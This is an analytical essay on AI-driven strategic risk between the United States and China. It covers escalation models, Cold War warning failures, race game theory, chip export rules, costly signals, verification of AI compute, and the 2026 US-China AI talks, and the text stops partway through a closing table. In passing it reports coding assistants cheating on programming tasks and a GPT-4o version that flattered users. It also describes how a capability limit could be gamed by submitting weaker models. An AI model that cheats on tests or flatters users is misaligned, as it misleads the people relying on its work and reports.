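Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favor making AI systems more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, so that the United States could survive a period of falling behind. Resilience addresses the commitment problem because a country that can withstand a stronger rival has less reason to attack it, and dispersing data centers makes a country a less tempting target.

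But some of these protections would make warning harder. If a government hides its data centers or moves them underground, a rival's analysts will have less to observe just when their leaders most need to know how much time they have. The rival may also conclude that the government is preparing for a secret race to superintelligence. Backup data centers in known places would give protection without hiding as much.

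## What can go wrong short of war?

A government that treats a rival's AI as a threat can end up less safe even if it never attacks. It may frighten the rival into arming, push its own developers to neglect safety, or make the evidence its analysts need harder to find. But if it worries only about overreacting, it may be unprepared for a rival that really is hostile.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

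In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two theories that give opposite advice on how to respond when a rival grows stronger.

In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor looking for weakness. War comes when it decides that other states lack the strength or the will to resist, so those states should arm and refuse concessions. The usual example is Hitler, who took more after Britain and France gave way in 1938. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe. Each arms out of fear, knows its own motives are defensive, and assumes the other side knows this too. It therefore takes the other side's arming as proof of hostility and arms further. Threats make the spiral worse, while concessions may stop it. Some historians explain the outbreak of war in 1914 roughly this way.

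A rival that doubles its spending on military AI could be a nervous state or an aggressor, and the spending can't show which. The government has to judge by what it already believes about the rival's intentions. A mistake either way does harm, because threats frighten a nervous state further and reassurance encourages an aggressor.

In a 1978 article, "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", Jervis argued that a spiral is more or less likely depending on whether outsiders can distinguish defensive forces from offensive ones and whether attacking is easier than defending.

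| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't tell defense from offense | Most dangerous, because even peaceful states prepare to attack | Spirals are possible but milder |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | Peaceful states can identify themselves, but aggressors are a serious problem | Safest |

If outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones, a state that buys offensive forces reveals something about its aims, and the deterrence model's advice becomes easier to justify. Otherwise, a peaceful state looks much like an aggressor.

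AI research is hard to classify by purpose, so it belongs in the top row. The column probably varies by field. In cyber operations, attackers and defenders can use the same models. In biology, attackers may have the advantage if a new pathogen takes months to design and a defense takes years to build. But Jervis was thinking mainly of armies and territory, and a pathogen does not capture territory by itself.

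Sarah Kreps applied Jervis's argument to AI in her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues. She thought the dilemma would be worse than with nuclear weapons because outsiders would have no equivalent of missile counts to check, and because private companies with their own timetables could cause an escalation that no government chose.

### RYAN and Able Archer

The Soviet Union once built a warning system around an intention its leaders feared. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then began Operation RYAN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", to look for signs of those preparations.

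Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, passed them the instructions his station received from Moscow. Officers had to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings at night and watch for blood drives. They also had to report the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid. Most of these signs have ordinary explanations, so their likelihood ratios were probably close to 1. According to Gordievsky, his colleagues did not expect an attack but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then treat the reports as confirmation that an attack was coming.

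The KGB also ran a computer model that compared Soviet and American power, using about 40,000 pieces of military, political and economic data. A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House, described the model. It gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Soviet officials thought their country would be safe with a score of 60, but by 1984 its score had fallen to about 45. The KGB used the score to judge the danger of attack, even though it measured relative strength and was little evidence of whether Washington wanted a war.

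In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner two months earlier, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert level.

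People still disagree about how close this came to war. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The 1990 review concluded that this estimate was overconfident and that the United States might have unknowingly put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, draws on Soviet-bloc archives to argue that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during the exercise and that RYAN was still far from fully working. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing for war.

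There is good evidence that the Soviet military took unusual precautions, but only weak evidence that Moscow was close to launching an attack. Gordievsky could describe what Moscow asked of its London officers, but he couldn't see what the Soviet leadership believed. If Rupp's account is right, one well-placed source on intentions was more useful than any number of observations of lit windows.

Kreps suggested that advanced AI could steady a crisis by simulating how each side would interpret the other's moves, though she warned against treating its output as neutral truth. The KGB's RYAN model was far cruder, but it also gives reason for caution about this idea, because it shows how a computer's output can reflect its owners' fears and still look like a measurement.

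### AlphaGo as a sign of American power

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The following year it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, at an event that observers saw as a contest between man and machine, according to Lawfare. AlphaGo had no military purpose, but DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company.

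In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, Xiao used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to study how the military reacted to AlphaGo. Xiao estimated what would have happened without AlphaGo using the synthetic control method, which builds a comparison from a weighted mix of similar cases that the event did not affect. Xiao found a significant increase in military publications on AI and called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

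The texts also suggest how the researchers interpreted AlphaGo. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes Xiao's finding that the researchers saw private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities". This is the clearest available evidence that a civilian AI result can affect a rival's military thinking. But the articles don't show that any weapons were built as a result, and some researchers may have cited AlphaGo because it helped them get funding.

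Their view of American companies was exaggerated but had some basis. Patell and Guest note that in 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million. American analysts say much the same about China. CNAS argues that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". That description may fit China better than the United States, but analysts on both sides can use such a view to count every commercial model as a military one.

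### Cutting corners

Fear of a rival can also make a country's own AI more dangerous. Miles Brundage argued in the 2025 collection that competitors will cut corners because advanced AI is hard to make safe and secure and being first brings rewards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

As evidence, he said that companies were giving outside testers only days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He also cited RAND researchers, who thought that leading companies were years away from being able to stop skilled state hackers, although the companies expected to build extremely capable systems sooner than that.

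Brundage accepted that testing may have become faster partly because companies had got better at it, but argued that they should then also have fixed more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and coding assistants cheated on programming tasks. His evidence is good on competition between companies but weaker on competition between countries, since a company competing for customers would take the same shortcuts even if China had no AI industry.

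Weak security matters for warning because a rival can steal a model it could not have built. A government that urges its companies to hurry may therefore speed up its rival too. Brundage also feared a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010.

### RAND's model of the race

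*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses either a careful pace or a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one will develop AGI. The winner gets A and the loser gets B, which is smaller in the cases that matter here. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one hurries, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either hurries, both suffer a harm c, which could come from misuse, loss of control or conflict.

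Hurrying pays, whatever the other country does, if:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the left side is 0.25 × 80 = 20. The table shows the payoffs for harms of 10 and 30. The numbers are invented.

| | Harm of 10 | Harm of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One hurries | 70 for it, 30 for the careful country | 50 for it, 10 for the careful country |
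| Both hurry | 50 each | 30 each |

With a harm of 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries hurry and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both were careful. With a harm of 30, neither country gains by hurrying if the other is careful. But a country that expects its rival to hurry should still hurry, because it would get 30 by hurrying and 10 by being careful.

A false alarm can therefore start a race that neither country wants. If analysts wrongly report that the rival is hurrying, their government hurries, the rival follows, and each ends up with 30 instead of 60. A warning could also increase what each government expects to gain from winning. If both came to believe that AGI would bring the winner new weapons worth another 50, the left side would rise to 32.5. That exceeds the harm of 30, so each would do better by hurrying even against a careful rival.

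Abraham and colleagues also model the game over many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each round. Caution is easier to sustain when AGI seems distant and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. In the example with a harm of 10, if both countries commit to a pace and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, caution is stable when its payoff per round is at least 1.1 higher than the payoff from hurrying. If the chance is 50%, the payoff must be at least 10 higher.

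The result depends largely on the assumption that the harm is the same whether one country hurries or both do. Under that assumption, a careful country whose rival hurries suffers the full harm anyway and gains nothing from its restraint. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption among the model's limitations. If two hurrying countries caused a harm of 60 instead of 30, a country with a hurrying rival would get 0 by joining the race and 10 by staying careful, and caution would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. The model also assumes that both governments know the payoffs and agree on them. It explains how a race could trap two sensible governments, but doesn't show that the United States and China are in that position.

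### American limits on China's computing power

The United States already has a policy aimed at a rival's general AI research capability. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes this as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, for both military and civilian purposes.

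A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 aims to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data center will use them to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. "Significant" means more than the equivalent of roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. Data centers that already supply this much have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass chips on to China.

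The restriction is officially meant to stop companies from getting around existing rules by renting remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that sensitive technology must not be "exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security", but does not mention a Chinese weapons program. The restriction depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it uses, so it applies to drug companies as well as weapons institutes.

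China objected on November 17, two days before the rule took effect. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The timing was awkward because Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump in Shenzhen within days (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026).

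The case for the rule as prudent denial is fairly strong. Computing power is one of the few parts of AI that a government can restrict, and a license requirement is nonlethal and reversible. The United States can also decline to sell China the means to build a weapon without proving that China has decided to build one. Under the cost-loss rule, even a small risk can justify a precaution that has only minor drawbacks.

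A Chinese analyst could reasonably see the rule as confirmation that the United States is hostile. Washington says its concern is security, but the rule also restricts computing power that China needs for medicine and industry. If the United States wanted to keep China weak and poor, it might adopt the same rule. The analyst might then recommend more military AI, as the spiral model predicts.

Washington's record does not fully fit either explanation. In January 2026 it had eased its policy on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A government determined to hold back Chinese AI would hardly have done that, and one that considered the chips a grave danger might not have either. Domestic politics may explain some of the November rule. Dille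 (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Xiao argues that states often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to disappear. On that view, China's progress toward making its own chips helped prompt the export controls.

The rule is therefore weak evidence of American military plans. China's protests are also weak evidence that it is afraid, because it would probably have protested even if it weren't. A secret increase in Chinese weapons research would be much better evidence of a spiral, but outsiders may not see it.

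### Lost evidence, lost research and inflated threats

Overreaction can reduce the evidence that warning depends on. Many Chinese AI models have open weights, so American analysts can test them. If every strong release led to new sanctions, the developers would have a reason to publish less. The analysts would then know less about Chinese AI and might assume the worst.

Export controls could have a similar effect. Brundage noted that if China builds a separate chip supply chain, outsiders may find it harder to track the world's computing power. The November rule could make tracking easier in the short term, because license applications should show who is renting what. The longer-term effect depends on how quickly China can replace American chips.

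Governments may also give up useful defensive research because they fear it will look threatening or cause an accident. In 2014 the United States paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause also covered animal research on MERS that scientists needed to test treatments, and officials later exempted some of these projects. The government was worried about accidents rather than foreign suspicion, but a ban on using AI to study dangerous pathogens could do similar harm, making a country look less threatening but leaving it less able to stop an outbreak.

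Some of the people who warn about a rival's AI also benefit from the warning. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes a warning from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that America's technological predominance was under threat. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It recommended raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. The commission may have been right about China, but its members' companies stood to gain from that spending. Armed services have similar incentives, and in 1960 the Air Force gave the highest forecast of Soviet missiles.

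Other companies gain from playing the threat down. Chipmakers lose sales when governments restrict exports, and Morrison Foerster reports that the Trump administration dropped an earlier worldwide licensing plan in 2025 amid protests from industry and allies. A minister should therefore ask any company what evidence it has for its view of the threat, whether it gains from playing the threat up or down.

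### The danger of complacency

The spiral model can become an excuse for ignoring a real threat. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built its biological weapons program while the United States was dismantling its own, so American restraint did not produce Soviet restraint. A government that explained every Chinese advance as a reaction to American policy could underestimate the danger, and would have little time to recover if defenses took ten years to build.

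Complacency can also do damage unnoticed. Officials can see the protests, countermeasures and larger budgets that a spiral produces, and perhaps reverse them. But outsiders may see no sign of a hidden weapons program until it succeeds, and until then an unprepared government looks as safe as one that faces no threat.

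## Can a state show that its AI is not meant for weapons?

Governments with no weapons program and governments hiding one both want their rivals to believe they have none. Reassurance therefore depends on costly signals, acts that convey intentions credibly because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking them. AI offers few such signals so far, because most promises of peaceful use are easy to imitate, and most ways of proving peaceful use would expose secrets or need technology that nobody has finished building.

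In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest asked how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals who were convinced would have less reason to attack before the AI was ready. The question is broader than weapons research, but AI-designed "wonder weapons" are among the dangers they had in mind. Most of their reasoning would apply equally to China.

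### Four kinds of costly signal

Patell and Guest took their list of signals from the political scientist Kai Quek. The signals differ in when a state bears the burden of sending them and in whether that burden depends on what the state does later.

| Signal | When the state pays | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A president publicly promises to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
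| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A government pays for research on making models obey published rules |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | A government commits itself to paying for outside audits every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its promise | A government places AI chips in another country, which can seize them if it attacks |

An invented example shows why these signals are not equally good. Suppose the leading state will soon have overwhelming power, and a war before then would leave each side 50 units worse off. A hostile state would gain 200 by using that power against its rival, while a peaceful one would gain nothing. The peaceful state would therefore give up as much as 50 to send a signal that prevented the war, but the hostile state would give up as much as 250, because it would avoid the war and also get to use its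 power afterward.

There is no sunk cost that a peaceful state would pay and a hostile one would refuse. The same is true of installment costs, which are paid over time. Patell and Guest proved this in a simple game between two states. The result is uncomfortable because spending heavily on safety is one of the easiest ways for a government to look responsible.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they raise the cost of the hostile act itself. If breaking the promise would cost at least 200, even a hostile state would gain nothing by breaking it. Both kinds of state would then send the signal, so the rival could not tell from it which kind it was facing. But the rival would no longer need to know, because neither kind would have a reason to break the promise.

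Raising the penalty to 200 would be difficult. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, which matters little to a state that no longer needs their help. A law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike would raise the political penalty somewhat, but its wording would matter. A 2014 bill, for example, covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but an attack by AI-enabled weapons might involve no troops and be over in a day.

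Patell and Guest therefore looked at escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable. Their best candidate was AI chips, because the United States could keep using chips in a foreign data center remotely while the host country kept the power to destroy them. An aggressive United States might try to seize the chips, but it would have to attack its rival and the host at the same time. The number of chips needed is harder to estimate. A deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer, and the chips would soon be out of date. Patell and Guest speculatively suggested depositing prized historical artifacts, which AI cannot make more plentiful.

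### Why today's promises may not last

The chip deposit illustrates what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A signal has to reassure a rival about how the United States would behave after AI had made it much stronger, but a country's good behavior while it still fears retaliation is poor evidence of how it would behave then. This is a version of the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot commit itself now to how it will act once it is stronger.

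They call the other difficulty the type shift problem. A state's "type" is how much it would want to exploit its advantage, and the standard theory assumes that this stays fixed. In reality presidents leave office, and the ones who stay may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Suppose that an attack by the stronger state would cost the rival 500, while a war now would still cost it 50. The rival should hold back only if:

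Chance of being attacked later × 500 ≤ 50

The rival can therefore tolerate at most a 10% chance. A sincere promise from the current president would not be enough if the rival saw a 15% chance that a later president would break it.

That calculation assumes the rival is certain that the United States will get overwhelming power. Patell and Guest concluded that such a rival would be very hard to reassure, particularly if it also expected the United States to use that power. Reassurance might still be possible, but it would take extensive policy effort and some technical breakthroughs.

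They were more hopeful about a rival with realistic doubts. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that AI can give any country such an advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would then attack. The combined chance is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12%, which is slightly too high. Modest measures that lowered the chance of attack to 30% would bring the combined chance to 9%. If the rival were certain of the first two conditions, the chance of attack would have to fall from 40% to 10%. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years also needs the promise to last only until then.

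This conclusion is sensible, but it depends on the rival still having doubts. Rapid progress in AI would tend to remove those doubts, so modest measures would stop being enough around the time reassurance mattered most.

Some signals could also backfire. Patell and Guest proposed that the Pentagon give Congress fuller reports on its most secret programs if those programs produced AI-derived weapons. They admitted that rivals might learn from this that such weapons were coming.

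### Guarantees that would remove the option

A foreclosure guarantee is an action that makes it extremely difficult or impossible for a state to later do what other states fear. For AI, a state could guarantee that its models lack certain abilities, such as designing new weapons, or that they would refuse to use those abilities even if their own government asked. A first step could be to write respect for sovereignty into a model specification, which describes how a developer intends its model to behave.

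If a rival believed such a guarantee completely, it would have nothing left to fear from the AI. Patell and Guest found four obstacles:

- Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse.
- The rival would have to check every powerful model it knew about and also satisfy itself that no secret ones existed.
- A model that never designs a weapon might still produce general science that people could use to build one.
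- A restricted model might help develop a successor without the restrictions.

The third obstacle is the most serious for weapons research. A model that could not help at all in making a biological weapon would probably be of little use for vaccines either, so a complete guarantee would mean giving up much of the AI's value.

Weapons may be easier to restrict than research. Patell and Guest discussed "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to recognize an attack correctly, and both its owner and its enemies would have reasons to fool it. A missile that disabled itself on entering a particular country's airspace would only need to determine its location. But that country would still have to believe that the owner had no missiles without this restriction.

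### What an inspection gives away

A state could allow inspections instead of relying on promises, but an inspection thorough enough to reassure other states may also reveal information they could use against it. Suppose a country's defense institute uses AI to study how pathogens could escape its vaccines. To confirm that the work is defensive, foreign inspectors would want to read the scientists' questions and the model's answers. Those records would also show which diseases the country has no protection against. If the inspectors read less, they could not tell whether the institute was developing weapons.

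Governments have good reason to worry that inspections will be used for spying. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that American spies had worked under cover on the UN teams inspecting Iraq's weapons. The inspections had served a real purpose, and Iraq had repeatedly lied to the inspectors, but its complaint about espionage was partly true.

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think this trade-off rules out conventional arms control for AI, so they place AI in the "dead zone". That may be too sweeping, because inspectors who only counted chips would learn little that was secret, though they would also learn little about weapons.

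### What older measures achieved

Nuclear safeguards are the most successful system for inspecting a dual-use technology. The IAEA's inspectors measure nuclear material and try to detect quickly if a country diverts enough for a bomb, which the agency counts as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors at first concentrated on sites that countries had declared, and Iraq ran a secret program alongside its declared one. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look more widely. For countries that accept it, the agency can report that it has found no sign of hidden nuclear material.

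Nuclear safeguards have never proved peaceful intent. Inspectors can account for Japan's plutonium, but they can't tell whether its leaders value the weapons option. Safeguards do make cheating slower and riskier. Vaynman and Volpe point out that Iran found its nuclear work harder to hide because it had already accepted safeguards when it began to pursue weapons capabilities.

South Africa has probably come closer than any other state to proving that it gave up a weapon. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and later let inspectors compare its records with its remaining uranium. A hostile state would not have done this, because it would have had to give up its bombs. A government that deleted a dangerous AI model would have trouble proving that it had given the model up, because it could not show that it had kept no copy.

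The Biological Weapons Convention relies on much weaker measures. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, and in 1991 they added defense programs, vaccine plants and past weapons work. In 2010 only about 70 of more than 160 members filed a declaration. The share has since risen, but in the 2020s it has been only a little over half of the nearly 190 members.

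The main problem is that nobody checks the declarations, and full participation would not solve it. The Soviet Union filed declarations from the start, in 1987, while it was running a large secret program. The United States left three defensive projects out of its declarations. If hostile and peaceful states are about equally likely to file, a declaration has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence of intent.

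The forms are still useful because they commit a government to a specific account. If intelligence analysts later find a large pathogen laboratory that the government did not declare, the omission is a program indicator, although it can have an innocent explanation, as the American case shows. A yearly declaration of large data centers and their main users might help in the same way. It would reassure nobody at first, but analysts could compare it with satellite images and power bills.

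### Checking what the chips are doing

In July 2025, Mauricio Baker, Miles Brundage and colleagues published an overview of ways to check AI work without reading all of it. They thought governments could eventually combine security features built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and information from people, for example through protected channels for whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still catch a violation. But some of the technology did not yet exist, and some had not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat it.

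One idea is to record a digital fingerprint of the work a data center does. Inspectors choose a few pieces at random and rerun them on computers that both countries trust. If the fingerprints match, the data center really did the work it declared, and the inspectors have not had to copy its models or take its data home. If a fraction q of the work is undeclared and they check n pieces, then:

Chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

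If 1% of a data center's work is undeclared, inspectors who check 300 pieces of work have about a 95% chance of finding some of it. That would work very well for detecting a large secret training run. But designing a weapon with an existing model might take only a millionth of a big data center's work, and the same 300 checks would then have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Even if they did, someone would have to decide whether a question about a virus was defensive. The method also covers only data centers that the inspectors know about.

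Another proposal, known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would build the rules into the chips. A chip might, for example, block the training of a model beyond an agreed size. The designers wrote in 2025 that the system could take several years to develop. In February 2026 Patell and Guest still described the technology for verifying claims about models as being at a relatively early stage, and no government is publicly known to have let a rival install any of it. For now, these proposals are better suited to limiting how governments build very large models than to proving what governments use them for.

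### An "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easy to recognize rather than trying to control AI itself. Otherwise, they expect AI to blur the distinction between military and civilian systems. A crewless warship needs no living quarters, for instance, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could look like any other cargo ship. Under their proposal, a group of leading states and companies would agree that AI in weapons must have some feature that civilian AI lacks, such as a digital watermark, distinct hardware or special safety rules.

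This group is called a cartel because its members would cooperate out of self-interest. Governments would see each other's forces more clearly. Companies might be able to charge governments higher prices, keep access to valuable markets, and get public help with following the rules. No single country could impose the rules because AI is too widespread, and an agreement between only the United States and China would leave out other important states and companies.

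Their main precedent is missiles and space rockets, which stopped looking alike once the United States and the Soviet Union put their missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack. The case shows that policy can make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart.

But neither country did this to reassure the other. Each would have wanted its missiles in silos whatever its rival did, so there was no agreement to cheat on. With AI, armies often have an incentive to use the same models as civilians, because a company that sells its model to banks and hospitals can also supply the best one to an army. Secrecy does lead to some separation. In November 2024, for example, Anthropic announced that it had put Claude, a commercial model, on a separate top-secret network so that the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons could evaluate the model's risks.

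Marking military systems also doesn't show that unmarked systems are civilian, because a state planning a surprise would leave the mark off. Inspectors would then have to search civilian systems for unmarked weapons, the intrusive inspection that the cartel was supposed to avoid.

The plan covers only AI inside weapons, which is its biggest limitation for warning. A model that helps a scientist design a pathogen never becomes part of the pathogen, so there would be nothing to mark. The cartel could make drone fleets easier to count and might prevent some false alarms about them, but it would do very little to show what a research model was for.

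### Moonshot's weaker hacking model

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot deliberately made a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at cyber attacks. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, reports that the company removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and practice tasks while trying to preserve its general programming skill. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, while a version without these measures scored 90.5%. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that extended what AI could do in cyber attacks.

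At first, nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures, as Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Outsiders could check them once Moonshot released the weights in early November. Few peaceful gestures in AI have been this easy for foreigners to test. This one also made the model less useful to people who test their own software for flaws.

But it is almost worthless as evidence about the Chinese government's intentions, because a state that wanted to attack other countries' computers would keep the stronger version for itself and give foreigners the weaker one. Moonshot's comparison suggests that the company had a stronger version. Moonshot may also have been anticipating a ban, since InternetUA reports that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software.

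Weakening the model's hacking skills makes more sense as protection against criminals, though even for that purpose the reduction was modest. The previous model had scored only 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the weakened model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor. The company would send a more convincing signal by letting outsiders examine the models it does not release. A hostile state would be reluctant to allow this, but so would an ordinary company with trade secrets.

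### A limit on capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

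Their suggested measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing tasks.

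These objections are even stronger if one country uses the measure to check another. To look strong, a model has to predict text well, which takes real ability unless it has already seen the test. But under a limit, a developer would want its model to look weak, and could submit an older one. It could also use reinforcement learning to make a model better at designing weapons without making it much better at predicting text.

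So far OpenAI has sacrificed very little for the proposal. It would become a costly signal if the company finished a model that exceeded a limit and held it back while competitors sold something similar. Kaplan's figures go slightly further than words, because they give competitors real information. Even a large sacrifice by an American company would be stronger evidence about the company than about the Pentagon. A Chinese official might well suspect that the leading companies were proposing a limit to preserve their lead.

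### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held the first AI dialogue of their current series in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. They also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

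Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account quoted Xi's call to keep AI under human control but did not mention an agreement on military decisions (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

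A hostile state could pledge that a person will approve any decision to use force without giving anything up. Outsiders can't see whether a person approved an order, and a person can approve a surprise attack. The pledge also covers only decisions to use force, so a government could keep it while using AI to design a new nerve agent. It may still reduce the danger of automated escalation, which is a good reason to want it.

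Events around the leaders' meeting did not make either side's assurances more convincing. The Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies on November 16, three days before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the restrictions as a test of the improved relationship. Mueller, who recommends reassurance as one way to avert attacks on AI programs, expects actions to matter more than words when the two conflict.

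Patell and Guest would still see some value in the talks. They regard private assurances as "cheap talk", but think regular meetings can give each side new evidence of the other's aims as leaders and circumstances change. Officials who already know each other could also later negotiate commitments that demand more of each side. Xi and Trump are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

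The incident channel may prove the most informative part. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who will staff it or what happens after an alert. A government could easily use it to pass on trivial incidents or complain about the other side's models. But promptly reporting a serious accident in its own laboratory would reveal a weakness and invite awkward questions about the laboratory's work, so a state with a secret weapons program there would have a strong reason to stay silent.

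## What should a government do on capability alone?

A rival can rarely prove that its AI is peaceful, so other governments must choose a response while still unsure. If they know only about capability, they can reasonably watch the rival more closely and take precautions that threaten nobody. They need program indicators before applying pressure, and strong evidence of both a weapon and an intention to use it before considering force. No author or government is known to have published this scheme as a whole. It combines proposals and past cases, and most of the cases have nothing to do with AI.

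### Three levels of response

| What analysts have found | What the government does | What would move it back down |
|---|---|---|
| Strong general AI, or a model past a dangerous-capability threshold | Watches more closely, tests the models it can get, strengthens its own defenses | Better defenses, or a rival that falls behind |
| Program indicators, such as officers taking over a pathogen laboratory | Asks for an explanation, consults allies, restricts sales to the suspect institute | An innocent explanation that outsiders can check |
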